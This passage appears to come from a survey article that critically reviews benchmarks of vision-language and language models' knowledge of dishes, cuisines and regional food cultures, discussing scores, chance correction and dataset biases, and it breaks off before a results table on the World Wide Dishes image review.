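*Food-500 Cap* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, including CLIP, on 24,700 photographs, 50 for each of 494 dishes. The models had to match each photograph to one of the 494 names, so random guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time. CLIP did best, with just over 40% correct. Leaving aside dishes with no clear origin, the models recognised Western and Latin American dishes best and Asian dishes less well. None of the seven regional groups was African.

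CLIP identified every photograph of bandeja paisa, a Colombian platter, but none of aburaage, a Japanese fried tofu. Ma and colleagues suspected that Japanese food was rarer in the training data, but they did not count how often it appeared. A classifier they trained on real photographs of the dishes was fairly even in accuracy across regions. This suggests that the Asian dishes are not much harder to tell apart by sight, which makes a gap in the training data a more plausible explanation.

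They also had models write captions and checked whether each caption contained the dish's name. One model, OFA, gave the full name for 11.5% of the Latin American photographs, 4.9% of the Chinese ones and 0.2% of the Indian ones. When any one word of the name was enough, the figures rose to 20.7%, 30.7% and 7.1%. Chinese food then scored higher than Latin American food because many Chinese dishes have English names that contain common words such as "soup".

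A year later, Zhou and colleagues tested language models on ingredients with a dataset they called FmLAMA. They completed sentences such as "X is a dish made with Y" with every candidate ingredient and ranked the ingredients by the probability the model gave them. They scored each ranking by its average precision:

AP = (1/n) Σ P(k),

where n is the number of ingredients on the reference list, the sum covers the ranks k at which those ingredients appear, and P(k) is the share of correct ingredients among the top k. If a dish has two listed ingredients and the model ranks them first and fourth, AP is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

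The test sentences were in English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Hebrew. Llama 3 did best in English for every country's dishes, including those of China and Russia. The language of the sentence mattered more than the language of the dish's name. English sentences with a dish name in another language led to higher scores than sentences entirely in that language. Naming the dish's country in the sentence also raised scores.

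Ranking ingredients has no fixed chance level like 1 in 4, so Zhou and colleagues used a baseline that lists the same ten common ingredients for every dish. The baseline's score varied widely between countries, as the table shows for English prompts.

| Origin of the dishes | Same ten ingredients every time | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| Italy | 18.1 | 29.6 |
| India | 11.6 | 37.6 |
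| United States | 11.1 | 36.6 |
| Russia | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| China | 8.6 | 30.4 |

Llama 3 scored almost the same on Italian and Chinese dishes, but it beat the baseline by 21.8 points on Chinese dishes and by only 11.5 on Italian ones, apparently because Italian dishes contain more of the ingredients that any model would guess. A ranking of countries by raw score would not show this difference, or that Llama 3 barely beat the baseline on Russian dishes.

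### WorldCuisines and its hints

WorldCuisines is a much larger test, based on a list of dishes that has the gaps described earlier. Winata and colleagues turned the list into 1,152,000 questions about photographs, 1,080,000 for training models and 72,000 for testing them. The questions come in 23 languages, seven of them in two varieties, such as formal and casual Japanese, for a total of 30 languages and dialects. Human translators, most of them native speakers, wrote the question templates.

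The main test set has 60,000 questions, but each of its four tasks uses only about 500 photographs, repeated in 30 languages. Repeating a photograph in more languages does not test whether a model knows more dishes. The collection covers 189 countries, and 500 photographs are too few to compare most of them.

In the main task, the model picks the dish's name from five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. To choose the four wrong dishes, Winata and colleagues converted each dish's name and description into a list of numbers and looked for dishes with similar lists. Two of the wrong dishes come from the same narrow category as the correct one, such as fried rice, one comes from the same broad category, such as rice, and one comes from the whole collection. In another task, the model picks the dish's country, and the wrong options are the countries of the wrong dishes,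 excluding any that also count as correct.

The question about the dish's name is asked with no hint, with a correct hint about the dish's location, or with a misleading one. In one example of a misleading hint, the photograph shows egg foo young, a Chinese omelette, but the person asking says they had lunch at a Japanese restaurant the day before. One of the options is chawanmushi, a Japanese savoury custard.

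The table gives the percentage of correct answers from some of the models tested in 2024, all of which newer models have since replaced.

| Model | Name, no hint | Name, correct hint | Name, misleading hint | Country | Name, no hint or options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 91.6 | 82.3 | 66.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.7 | 82.9 | 64.0 | 67.9 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.1 | 81.0 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 12.8 |
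| GPT-4o mini | 72.8 | 81.7 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 10.3 |
| Pixtral 12B | 56.7 | 70.7 | 52.1 | 46.7 | 1.2 |
| Molmo-E 1B | 18.8 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 0.0 |

After correction for chance, the misleading hint reduced GPT-4o's score from 86% to 78% and GPT-4o mini's from 66% to 47%. Yesterday's lunch is irrelevant to today's dish, so mentioning it would not change the answer of a model that firmly recognised egg foo young. GPT-4o mini seems to have only weakly recognised many of the dishes it named correctly without a hint, since a mention of another country was enough to change its answer.

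Winata and colleagues drew a separate random sample of photographs for each version, so the comparison is imperfect. With 500 photographs per version, a difference of about 5 points could be chance, and a harder sample would lower every model's score. GPT-4o's fall of 6 points is therefore only weak evidence, but falls of 14 or 15 points are too large for sampling to explain.

A model can score higher with a correct hint even if it doesn't recognise more dishes. When asked what a dish is called in Brazil, it can pick "coxinha" from the options because the word looks Portuguese, without using the photograph.

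GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 21.9% when it had no options to choose from. It could no longer rule out wrong answers, and strict marking probably also contributed. Winata and colleagues accepted a dish's name in any of the languages they had, but marked a correct name wrong if it was missing from their list. The models did similarly badly at naming the dishes in BORSch from photographs.

The results by language are easier to interpret because the same photographs were used for every language. When models had to write a dish's name, they did worst in several languages with non-Latin scripts, including Arabic, Korean, Japanese and Marathi, though not in Chinese. When they had to write the dish's country, they did poorly in Chinese, Cantonese, Hokkien and Yoruba but fairly well in Japanese, Korean, Thai and Azerbaijani. The gap between languages with a lot of data and languages with little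 was smaller on multiple-choice questions. If a model can pick the right name in Yoruba but can't write it, its difficulty is with writing Yoruba rather than recognising the food.

### When the setting gives the wrong answer

In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), Irawan, Hanif and colleagues ran the multiple-choice questions on GPT-5, a model from August 2025. It scored 92.7% on dish names and 78.4% on countries, or 91% and 73% after correction for chance. GPT-5 made so few errors on names that the test can no longer distinguish well between leading models, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

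Irawan and colleagues therefore made the task harder by adding misleading clues to the photographs. They collected 243 items from 57 countries, 181 of them dishes and the rest clothing and musical instruments. They pasted a small flag or landmark from another country into a corner of each photograph, then asked 14 versions of recent models to name the item and its country of origin, without giving them options to choose from. A flag reduced accuracy by up to 18.4%, and a landmark by up to 6.9%. When they used an image generator to blend the clues into the scene, accuracy fell about twice as much on average as with pasted clues.

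GPT-5 lost more accuracy on items from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East than on those from Southeast Asia, where local researchers have recently built large datasets. Irawan and colleagues suggest that these datasets may explain the difference, although they could not check GPT-5's training data.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *World in a Frame*, tested models on photographs of 247 dishes from WorldCuisines and World Wide Dishes. They showed each dish alone on a plain white background, then used image generators to place it in front of streets and landmarks from five continents. People checked the edited pictures. Across ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the street and landmark backgrounds lowered accuracy on the country of origin by about 14 percentage points. Placing a second dish from another country next to the first had much less effect.

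The models had evidently learned to link countries with surroundings as well as with food. This usually helps them identify the country, since most photographs of Kenyan food, for example, have Kenyan surroundings. A person who didn't know a dish would look at the background too. But a model that uses the background can score well on identifying countries without recognising the dishes.

### Separating language from knowledge in African tests

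WorldCuisines includes only one language from sub-Saharan Africa, Yoruba. In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) cover 15, spoken in 12 countries. They hired native speakers living there to write roughly 500 questions per language, each based on a picture, and encouraged them to use their own photographs. A second native speaker reviewed the questions. Food is one of ten subjects, and the main results don't separate it from the others, so the scores measure knowledge of African life in general.

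Each question has four options and is written in both an African language and English. The prompt names the country. The table shows accuracy for three of the models, with chance-corrected scores in brackets.

| Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% (72%) | 76.3% (68%) |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% (40%) | 41.5% (22%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% (33%) | 31.3% (8%) |

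Qwen did little better than guessing in African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model from 2025, did almost as well in African languages as in English. When the researchers removed the answer options, Gemini answered only 38% of the English questions correctly, as judged by another language model. Smaller models did worse, and they scored close to zero on spoken questions in African languages.

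To find out whether the models lacked language skills or knowledge, Tonja and colleagues also gave them two text-only tests in the same languages. On one of these, a general knowledge test called AfriMMLU, Qwen's accuracy was 38 points lower in African languages than in English, compared with 18 points lower on the questions about African life. From comparisons like this, they conclude that weak language skills are the main problem and that gaps in cultural knowledge are smaller.

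The size of these falls is misleading, however, because Qwen started only 25 points above chance on the questions about African life, compared with 49 on AfriMMLU's general-knowledge questions. It lost nearly the same proportion of its above-chance score on both, keeping 25% on African life and 23% on AfriMMLU. Gemma kept 55% on African life and 34% on AfriMMLU, perhaps because a picture helps when a model can only partly interpret the question.

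The drop in scores from English to African languages mainly reflects language rather than cultural knowledge, because both versions ask about the same things. Gaps in cultural knowledge would lower the English scores. In English, Gemini got 21% of the questions wrong and Qwen got half wrong, but those errors could also come from misread pictures or ambiguous questions. Telling these causes apart would require scores from local people on the same questions, and a matching set of questions about European life.

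The design therefore isolates the effect of language fairly well, but the effect of cultural knowledge much less well. Language explains very little of the remaining error for Gemini, but a great deal of it for smaller models, which are cheaper to run and more likely to work on a phone.

### Greek and Italian food as a comparison

European dishes can be difficult for general models too. In *OliveGemma*, Zaridis, Tsiokris and colleagues (2026) combined 17,340 photographs from three European research projects, mostly of Greek and Italian food, with 216 labels. They fine-tuned PaliGemma 2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on one third of the photographs, used another third to monitor training, and tested it on the remaining third. They did this three times so that every photograph was used for testing.

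The general models received the full list of 216 labels and had to copy out the five most likely ones in order. A random first choice would be correct less than 0.5% of the time.

| Model | First choice correct | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| OliveGemma | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.7% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 46.4% | 72.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.6 | 28.6% | 47.6% |

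The last three are their developers' lighter models from 2026, and Zaridis and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the scores do not show what the leading models can do.

They attribute OliveGemma's lead to its training on the cuisine. That surely helped, but the labels may also have played a part. The list includes "pasta bolognese", "spaghetti al ragu" and "penne al ragu", as well as both "lettuce" and "lettuce salad". It also has "red apple", "green apple" and "mela", the Italian word for apple. A general model that answers "red apple" gets no credit if the photograph is labelled "mela". A model trained on the same collection can learn which label the collection's builders used, perhaps from the plate or the lighting.

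The results for DenseNet-121 support this explanation. DenseNet-121, a small image classifier that predates today's chatbots, beat Gemini by 11 points even though the researchers retrained only its final layer. It can hardly contain more information about Mediterranean food than Gemini does, but it was trained on these labels. Gemini also put the correct label among its top five 93% of the time, which suggests that it usually recognised the kind of food but chose the wrong one of several similar names.

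The collection contains foods that seem likely to be rare in web data, such as stamnagathi, a wild green from Crete and one of four boiled greens on the list. Zaridis and colleagues give only overall scores, so it is unclear whether models fail on these foods while recognising tiramisu. Their results show that models don't always score well on European food, but nobody ran the same test on another cuisine to see how Greek food compares.

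### Rarity or a Western divide

Ma and colleagues' results fit a divide between Western and non-Western food fairly well, except that models did as well on Latin American dishes as on Western ones. Later results fit it less well. Kim and colleagues found that, when food was shown on a plain white background, accuracy was high for India, South Korea, Japan and China as well as Italy, Poland and the United States. When models were wrong, they often assigned African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European ones to the United States. In Irawan and colleagues' test, when GPT-5 gave a wrong answer other than the one suggested by the misleading clue, its most frequent answers included India (9.1%), China (6.7%) and Japan (3.0%).

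Models attribute many African dishes to India, which a simple preference for the West would not explain. They seem to favour countries that appear often in the training data, including several in Asia. This is an inference, because neither team counted the training images, but it agrees with Udandarao and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with frequency.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the food knowledge of newer models doesn't depend directly on the amount of data about a country, which seems to conflict with the evidence above. They compared each model's ingredient score for a country with the number of that country's dishes in their dataset. The correlation was 0.60 for BERT, an old model, but only 0.05 for Qwen2 and 0.13 for Llama 3.

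The number of dishes listed for a country is a poor measure of how often each dish appears in training text. Iran had only 21 dishes in the English test, yet Llama 3 scored higher on them than on any other country's dishes. Those 21 may well be Iran's best-known dishes, while the 285 American ones include many obscure ones. Rarity is a property of individual dishes, so comparing 14 national averages can't reveal much about it.

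A more direct test would compare the two explanations dish by dish:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log f + β₂ W,

where f is the number of training examples of the dish and W is 1 for a Western dish and 0 for any other. If rarity explains the whole difference, β₂ will be close to zero once f is in the equation. If Western dishes still do better at the same frequency, something else is at work, such as better photographs, more consistent names or distractors that are easier to rule out. Ma and colleagues' 494 dishes would suit this analysis well for models whose training images are public.

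On present evidence, rarity is the better explanation, but not a complete one. A rare dish with an unusual shape may be easier to recognise than a common soup, which could be why Llama did better on BORSch's Tajik dishes than on its Russian ones.

### Testing models on their own textbook

Developers also train models on Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, Winata and colleagues' two sources, and this affects the scores in several ways.

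The most obvious problem is that a model may have seen the test photographs in training. Commons files often have descriptive names. The dataset's example for dorayaki, a Japanese pancake filled with bean paste, is a file called "Dorayaki_001_(3).jpg". A developer who collected that image with its file name would have given the model both the test photograph and the name of the dish. Winata and colleagues kept the dishes in their training and test questions separate, but a model could still have seen the photographs during pretraining. The test questions have also been public since 2024, so later models may have seen those too.

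The test also leaves out the dishes that models are least likely to know, because every dish needed its own Wikipedia page. This probably makes the gap between countries look smaller than it is. If even Italian village specialities have pages but only the most famous Cameroonian dishes do, the test compares all kinds of Italian food with the best-documented Cameroonian food. A model could do equally well on both and still fail on most of what people in Cameroon eat.

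The answers come from Wikipedia as well. If a page assigns a shared dish to one country, the test marks a model correct for repeating the page and may mark it wrong for answering from a fuller history. Zhou and colleagues' ingredient lists from Wikidata have the same problem, although their human judges could overrule the lists.

Tests built from people's own photographs avoid much of this. Afri-MCQA's contributors used some images from open websites, but Tonja and colleagues kept these to a minimum and used no language models to write the questions. Gemini's 79% in English is therefore less likely to come from memorised pictures than GPT-5's 93% on WorldCuisines. But the difference between the two scores can't measure how much memorisation helps, because the tests also differ in subject, model and number of answer options.

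## Tests of regional cuisines within one country

Most of the tests so far check whether a model can identify the country a dish comes from. A model could pass them all and still treat a country's cooking as a single cuisine. China is a good test case because people have documented its food at length and Chinese companies build some of the leading models. If models can't tell its regional cuisines apart, a general shortage of data about the country is unlikely to be the reason.

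A model may assign a dish to the wrong region because it never learned where the dish comes from. Or it may have learned this but fail to use it when shown a photograph, even though it gives the right region when given the dish's name. More text about the dish would help in the first case but might not in the second.

### Photographs that were never online

In *FoodieQA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 14 regional types of Chinese cuisine. To keep the test pictures out of the models' training data, they asked people in China to send photographs that had never been on the web, and kept 389 of the 502 they received. Native Chinese speakers wrote or checked the questions, which cover flavour, ingredients and cooking methods as well as region.

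In one task, the model had to choose which of four photographs fitted a question. With the questions in Chinese, people got 91.7% right, GPT-4o 86.4% and the best open model 50.9%. On questions about a single photograph, people got 74.4% right, GPT-4o 72.7% and the best open model 52.7%. The 74.4% includes random guesses about unfamiliar cuisines, and people got 81.8% right on food they knew.

Li and colleagues also replaced the private photographs with web images of the same dishes, where they could find any. Three open models then scored 1.5 to 4.2 points higher. The models may have seen the web images in training, or the web images may be clearer, but differences this small could also be chance.

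### Sixteen cuisines from one recipe site

*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested regional knowledge more directly. The researchers started with nearly 240,000 records from MeishiChina, a recipe-sharing site, and selected 587 dishes. Of these, 200 are Chinese and the rest are from nine other countries. Each dish has a photograph, a list of ingredients, written instructions and photographs of the cooking steps.

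In the standard test, the model matches one kind of information about a dish to another, for example by choosing which of four ingredient lists fits a photograph. Leading models scored 94% to 97%.

The regional test uses 189 of the Chinese dishes, from 16 regional cuisines. Each dish has two questions, one showing the finished dish and one showing the cooking steps, for a total of 378. The model chooses the cuisine from four options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

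| Model | Developer's country | Finished dish | Cooking steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 59.8 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 60.3 | 51.9 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | United States | 48.1 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | China | 51.3 | 37.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | United States | 44.4 | 42.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | China | 48.1 | 38.6 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | United States | 46.0 | 39.7 | 42.9 |
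| Gemma 4 26B | United States | 40.7 | 35.4 | 38.1 |

The cooking steps show techniques and seasonings that the finished dish may hide, yet all the models except GPT-5.1 did worse with them.

Five people answered 100 of the regional questions. They averaged 61.2%, and their majority vote was right 69.0% of the time. Zeng and colleagues report that the best models scored 12.9 points below the majority vote, but this compares individual models with the pooled knowledge of five people. The best models scored only 5 points below the average person, and with 100 questions the human score could be off by nearly 10 points either way.

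The five people's agreement with one another was 0.634, where 1 is complete agreement. If that is the share of matching answers, two people agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the answer key. Some of the answers may therefore be debatable. Hakka communities, for example, live in several provinces whose cuisines have their own labels in the test. All the dishes also come from one website, whose categories contain mistakes. Zeng and colleagues removed 25 dishes with the wrong origin, including "Mexican bread", a Chinese bakery item filed under Mexican food. They corrected another 11 labels but may have missed some errors.

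### Why the two scores are hard to compare

Zeng and colleagues call the fall from about 95% to about 50% a "knowledge-application gap" and argue that the models have culinary knowledge but can't apply it. Both tests offer four options, so the format doesn't explain the fall, but the two sets of options are very different, as the paper acknowledges. A model can match a photograph of prawns and peas to a list containing prawns and peas without knowing anything about Chinese food. The differences between Zhejiang cuisine and neighbouring Huaiyang cuisine are less visible. A high score on the standard test therefore doesn't show that a model has the knowledge the regional test requires.

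A second comparison, between the four-way questions and a set of yes/no questions, has a similar problem. Random guessing would answer a quarter of the four-way questions correctly but half of the yes/no questions, so the raw scores understate the difference. The table corrects both sets of scores for chance.

| Model | Four-way | Four-way, corrected | Yes/no | Yes/no, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
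| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 94% | 81.4% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 96% | 78.6% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% | 95% | 72.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.7% | 93% | 70.7% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.8% | 72% | 69.0% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.4% | 85% | 64.4% | 29% |

The correction more than doubles most of the gaps. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap grows from 24 points to 50. Qwen3.5-35B looks most consistent in raw scores, with a gap of 10 points, but after correction GPT-5.5 has the smallest gap, at 31 points compared with Qwen's 34.

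Part of the gap between the yes/no and four-way results comes from harder questions, not the format. Four of the ten yes/no tasks concern cuisines. Two involve judging whether a dish belongs to a named cuisine, and two involve judging whether two dishes share one. The four-way set has no such tasks. Judging whether two photographs show the same cuisine was among the hardest yes/no tasks.

People also find cuisines harder to judge. Five people averaged 86.9% on a separate sample of the benchmark's standard questions. The paper compares this average with the models' yes/no scores, which implies that these were yes/no questions too. If so, the average is 74% after correcting for guessing. On the regional questions, the corrected scores are 48% for the human average and 41% for the best models, which scored 56.1% before correction.

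### Whether the errors look like guesses

Zeng and colleagues considered two explanations for the low regional scores. The models might have real but imprecise knowledge of regional cooking, or they might use visual shortcuts instead, such as the red of chilli oil.

To decide between these explanations, they grouped the 16 cuisines into five families, one of which contains Sichuan, Hunan and Guizhou. They reasoned that a model with imprecise knowledge would mostly confuse related cuisines, so it might mistake a Cantonese dish for a Hakka one but not for a north-eastern one. If the model relied on shortcuts, its errors should be spread evenly across the cuisines.

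They tested ten models, one of them at two reasoning settings. Depending on the model and setting, between 9.8% and 22.4% of errors stayed within the right family. They calculated that random guessing would produce 18.1%. Nine of the 11 results did not differ significantly from that, and the other two were lower. They concluded that the models were using visual shortcuts.

Shortcuts would also lead models to confuse related cuisines that look alike. Hunan cooking uses plenty of chilli too, so a model that identified Sichuan dishes only by their red oil would often mislabel Hunan dishes as Sichuan.

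The baseline of 18.1% is also doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, at least one of the three wrong options comes from the same family as the right answer. A guessing model would then choose a related cuisine in about a third of its errors, or 32% after allowing for north-western cuisine, which is a family of its own. All 11 results are well below 32%. The 18.1% figure is roughly what guessing would give if the wrong options came at random from all the other cuisines.

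If the appendix is right, the models avoided related cuisines when they made mistakes, which neither explanation predicts. This could happen if the models tend to choose a few famous cuisines whatever the picture shows. The questions are public, so other researchers can check which rule the team followed.

The second piece of evidence for shortcuts is the difference in accuracy between cuisines. Across the 11 results, models matched 78.4% of Sichuan dishes to the correct cuisine but only 18.8% of Anhui dishes, such as slow-braised ham with bamboo shoots. Zeng and colleagues attribute this gap to Sichuan food's distinctive look. Sichuan food is also very popular, so training data probably contains more pictures of it, but the researchers did not count those pictures.

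A high score for Sichuan dishes does not show that models recognise them, because a model that answered "Sichuan" whenever it was an option would get every Sichuan dish right. The score for Anhui is below the 25% expected from guessing, so models may rarely choose Anhui. However, the test has only seven Anhui dishes, and a different seven could give a very different score. The result for Shandong is more reliable because it is based on 32 dishes, the most for any cuisine in the test. Shandong cuisine is one of China's most prestigious, but it has no striking look, and the models scored 29.5% on it, barely better than guessing. This fits the explanation based on appearance better than one based on fame.

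In FoodieQA, by contrast, no model did especially well on Sichuan food. In some questions, models had to choose between four photographs taken from groups sorted by cuisine and type of food. All four dishes could therefore look like Sichuan food, in which case recognising the style would not help.

### When a name works better than a picture

In the most informative experiment in CulturalMenuBench, Zeng and colleagues gave three models the Chinese names of the same 189 dishes, without pictures, and the same four options. They first removed words that gave away the cuisine from the 20 names that contained them.

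| Model | From the photograph | From the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3% | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 67.2% |

They conclude that the models have learned where the dishes come from but can't use this information when shown a picture. The first half is fairly well supported, although a dish's name can contain clues, such as a local ingredient. The second half is less certain. Unless a model relies on style alone, it has to recognise the dish in a photograph before it can use what it has learned about the region, so it may fail because it doesn't recognise the dish.

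A rough calculation shows how much recognition could explain. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of the dishes, places those as accurately as it does from their names, and guesses the rest. Its score from photographs is then

a = r·n + (1 − r) × 0.25,

where n is its score from names. For GPT-5, r comes to (0.582 − 0.25) / (0.698 − 0.25) = 0.74. For Kimi K2.6 it is 0.82, and for Qwen3.6-Plus 0.60. The whole difference between names and pictures would therefore disappear if the models failed to recognise between 18% and 40% of the dishes. That is quite possible. The standard test lets a model choose a name from four options, and models do far worse when they have to produce the name themselves, as GPT-4o did on WorldCuisines.

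Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues also suggests that the models often couldn't name the dish in the photograph. Telling them to reason in steps, starting by identifying the dish, raised scores by only 1 to 2 points, while supplying the name along with the photograph raised them by about 10 to 14 points. If the models could already name the dishes and merely failed to connect them with a region, the instruction to identify the dish should have helped almost as much as the name did.

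In FoodieQA, with one version of the instructions, a small Chinese model called Yi-VL-6B scored 49.6% from photographs alone and 73.8% when it was also given the dish's name. Li and colleagues suggested that the model's main difficulty was recognising the dishes. Another model, Idefics2, did not improve when given the names, so it may have lacked the knowledge altogether.

Models sometimes fail to recall facts about things they recognise. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) separated recognition from recall by first asking models to name the subject of a picture. Even when models recognised the subject, they answered questions about it less accurately from the picture than from its name. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) also found that models struggle to recall facts from pictures, though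 most can do it to some extent. Asking models to name regional dishes before answering questions about them would show how much of the difference in CulturalMenuBench comes from recognition and how much from recall.

Either way, the result complicates the claim that under-representation causes these errors, because the models' training text evidently contains enough about most of these dishes for a model to learn their regions. Counting mentions in that text might reveal no gap. The models may instead lack captioned photographs that connect each dish's appearance with its name, or training that connects pictures with facts. Photographs could be scarce even for a dish that Chinese websites discuss at length. Missing knowledge may still explain some of the roughly 30% of dishes that models misplaced even when given the name, though disputed labels probably explain some too.

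### Chinese and American models

The regional scores show no clear advantage for Chinese developers' models on Chinese food. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score in the main comparison, and the two Qwen models came close to GPT-5 Mini. Qwen's developer is Alibaba, where most of the CulturalMenuBench team works. When models had only the dishes' names, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than both Chinese models.

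The comparison is somewhat unfair to the American models, because Zeng and colleagues ran the GPT models at a low reasoning setting to save time. When they ran GPT-5 at a high setting, its score rose from 53.2% to 57.1%, the highest of any model tested. The models also differ in size, and newer ones have since replaced them.

A small test on Italian food suggests that models may have a home advantage. Zeng and colleagues took 50 dishes from Giallozafferano, an Italian recipe site, and asked four models to recognise each dish and then choose its region. All four recognised at least 92% of the dishes but matched fewer to the correct region, so the problem is not confined to non-Western food. GPT-5.1 chose the correct region for 80%, 32 points higher than its score on photographs of finished Chinese dishes. The three Chinese models did so for 56% to 68%, only 5 to 12 points higher than their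 scores on Chinese food.

One would expect this pattern if Chinese models had relatively more training data about Chinese food. But it depends on a single American model and so few dishes that each score could be off by more than 10 points.

### Regional tests in India and Indonesia

Tests in other countries rarely report regional scores for food alone. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) contains 21,853 text questions about 16 aspects of Indian culture, including cuisine. GPT-4o correctly answered 93% of the questions about countries and 80% of those about Indian states. The 93% score is a weak basis for comparison because the whole collection is about India, so a model that always answered "India" could do very well.

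Models did worst on Bihar, Jharkhand and several north-eastern states, including Sikkim and Tripura, and better on Delhi and Maharashtra. Bihar has more than 100 million people, so a small population can't explain its low scores. Cuisine was one of the weaker subjects, along with art and costume.

*DRISHTIKON* (2025), which adds pictures, found a similar spread. Models scored higher on Kerala, Gujarat and West Bengal than on Mizoram and Lakshadweep, a group of small islands. It attributes this to the first three states getting more media coverage and so appearing more often in training data, but it did not measure how often any state appears.

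Some models make more basic errors than confusing one region's food with another's. *Thought-For-Food* (2025) tested two small vision-language models on questions about plates of Indian food and found that they lost accuracy mainly because they mistook Indian items for Western ones.

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both Indonesia as a whole and one of its provinces, West Java, which has roughly 50 million people. About 31% of the questions concern food. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 61.8% for Indonesia and 49.2% for West Java. It was 47.2% for Assam, in north-eastern India, but the test has no score for India as a whole.

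Their results for pictures and names are the reverse of those in CulturalMenuBench. When models had to match an item to its region, they got 69.8% right from a picture and 52.0% from its name. An image generator made the pictures, and its instructions included the region, so a picture could show local surroundings as well as the food. Tan and colleagues found that models scored about the same on real photographs, but those can also contain clues from the surroundings. CulturalMenuBench's photographs may contain fewer such clues, since every dish comes from the same Chinese site. The results of *myFoodQA*, a test of 20 dishes from Myanmar, are similar to CulturalMenuBench's, with models doing well on text questions and much worse on pictures.

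Tan and colleagues also trained models on the text questions alone, which raised the models' scores on picture questions by about 16% on average. More text can therefore improve answers about pictures, at least when a model already recognises what the picture shows.

Researchers can look for missing knowledge by giving a model relevant text and seeing whether its answers improve. Kartiyasa, Cao and Li did this in *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026), using *IndoCulture* (2024), a set of 2,429 text questions about food and other aspects of life in 11 Indonesian provinces. They extracted facts about Indonesian culture from 151 local journals and gave each model the 20 passages that best matched each question. The best model's score rose from 75.4% to 79.3%, and a smaller model's from 64.2% to 74.5%.

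These gains suggest that the models lacked some of the facts, but they don't prove that the facts were missing from the training data. When Kartiyasa and colleagues added Indonesian Wikipedia to the collection, the best score rose again, to 81.4%, even though the models' training data already included Wikipedia articles. A model can evidently benefit from being given text that was probably in its training data.

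## Generated pictures of dishes judged by people who eat them

Unlike recognition tests, tests of image generation usually have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether each picture shows the dish. Outsiders often can't tell. The World Wide Dishes project had people from the countries concerned judge AI-generated pictures of some of the dishes in its collection.

### How volunteers gathered the dishes

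In the spring of 2024, Magomere and colleagues collected 765 dishes from 201 contributors, who linked the dishes to 106 countries and named them in 131 languages. Contributors used an online form to describe dishes from their own backgrounds, including the ingredients and how people eat them, and could add photographs. A leaderboard of countries encouraged people to enter more dishes.

*The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that public posts on social media brought in few dishes. The project's ambassadors did most of the recruiting, approaching friends and relatives one at a time. The organisers had planned to communicate through mailing lists, but set up WhatsApp groups because contributors wanted them. The ambassadors also warned that many people in their home regions had only 2G mobile connections, so the organisers built a website that worked on 2G,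 and 62% of contributors reached it from a phone. When contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo couldn't get online at all, an ambassador entered their dishes for them.

Local knowledge changed what the project recorded. People in early focus groups suggested questions the organisers would not have thought of, such as which utensils people use. One ambassador noticed that the collection had few dishes from the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three major ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to tell others about the project. Another timed requests for Egyptian dishes to Ramadan, when families cook food they don't make at other times.

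The organisers treated contributors as experts on their own food. They didn't check anyone's qualifications or decide where a dish originated, and 101 of the dishes belong to more than one region. Many dishes had no better authority. A Cameroonian contributor who found little online about some dishes asked their mother and grandmother instead. The policy also avoids arguments about ownership, because a contributor only has to know what people eat at home.

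However, an entry may describe one household's habits. At one point the leaderboard listed 85 Algerian dishes from four contributors and 33 Philippine dishes from one. Entries from so few people are enough to show that a dish exists, but they are weak evidence of how a whole country serves it.

### How the review worked

For the review, Magomere and colleagues chose 30 dishes from each of six countries: Algeria, Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the United States. They added dishes to the American list to cover more of the country's regions and cultures. They then had DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw each dish from one plain prompt, which gave the country and the dish's local name and asked for a photograph of the food, ready to eat. They didn't refine the wording because they wanted to see what an ordinary user would get. Judging by the totals, each generator made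 about five pictures of each dish.

The 52 reviewers, who included some of the researchers and ambassadors, judged pictures of food from their own countries. For each picture, they said how well they knew the dish, rated the image quality and said whether it showed food at all. If it did, they said whether it was the dish in the prompt and how closely it matched what they expected. They could also tick boxes for details such as incorrect utensils, an unexpected setting or a disturbing image, and explain their answers in their own words.

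The table shows the results as percentages. The last column is the average for the three generators.

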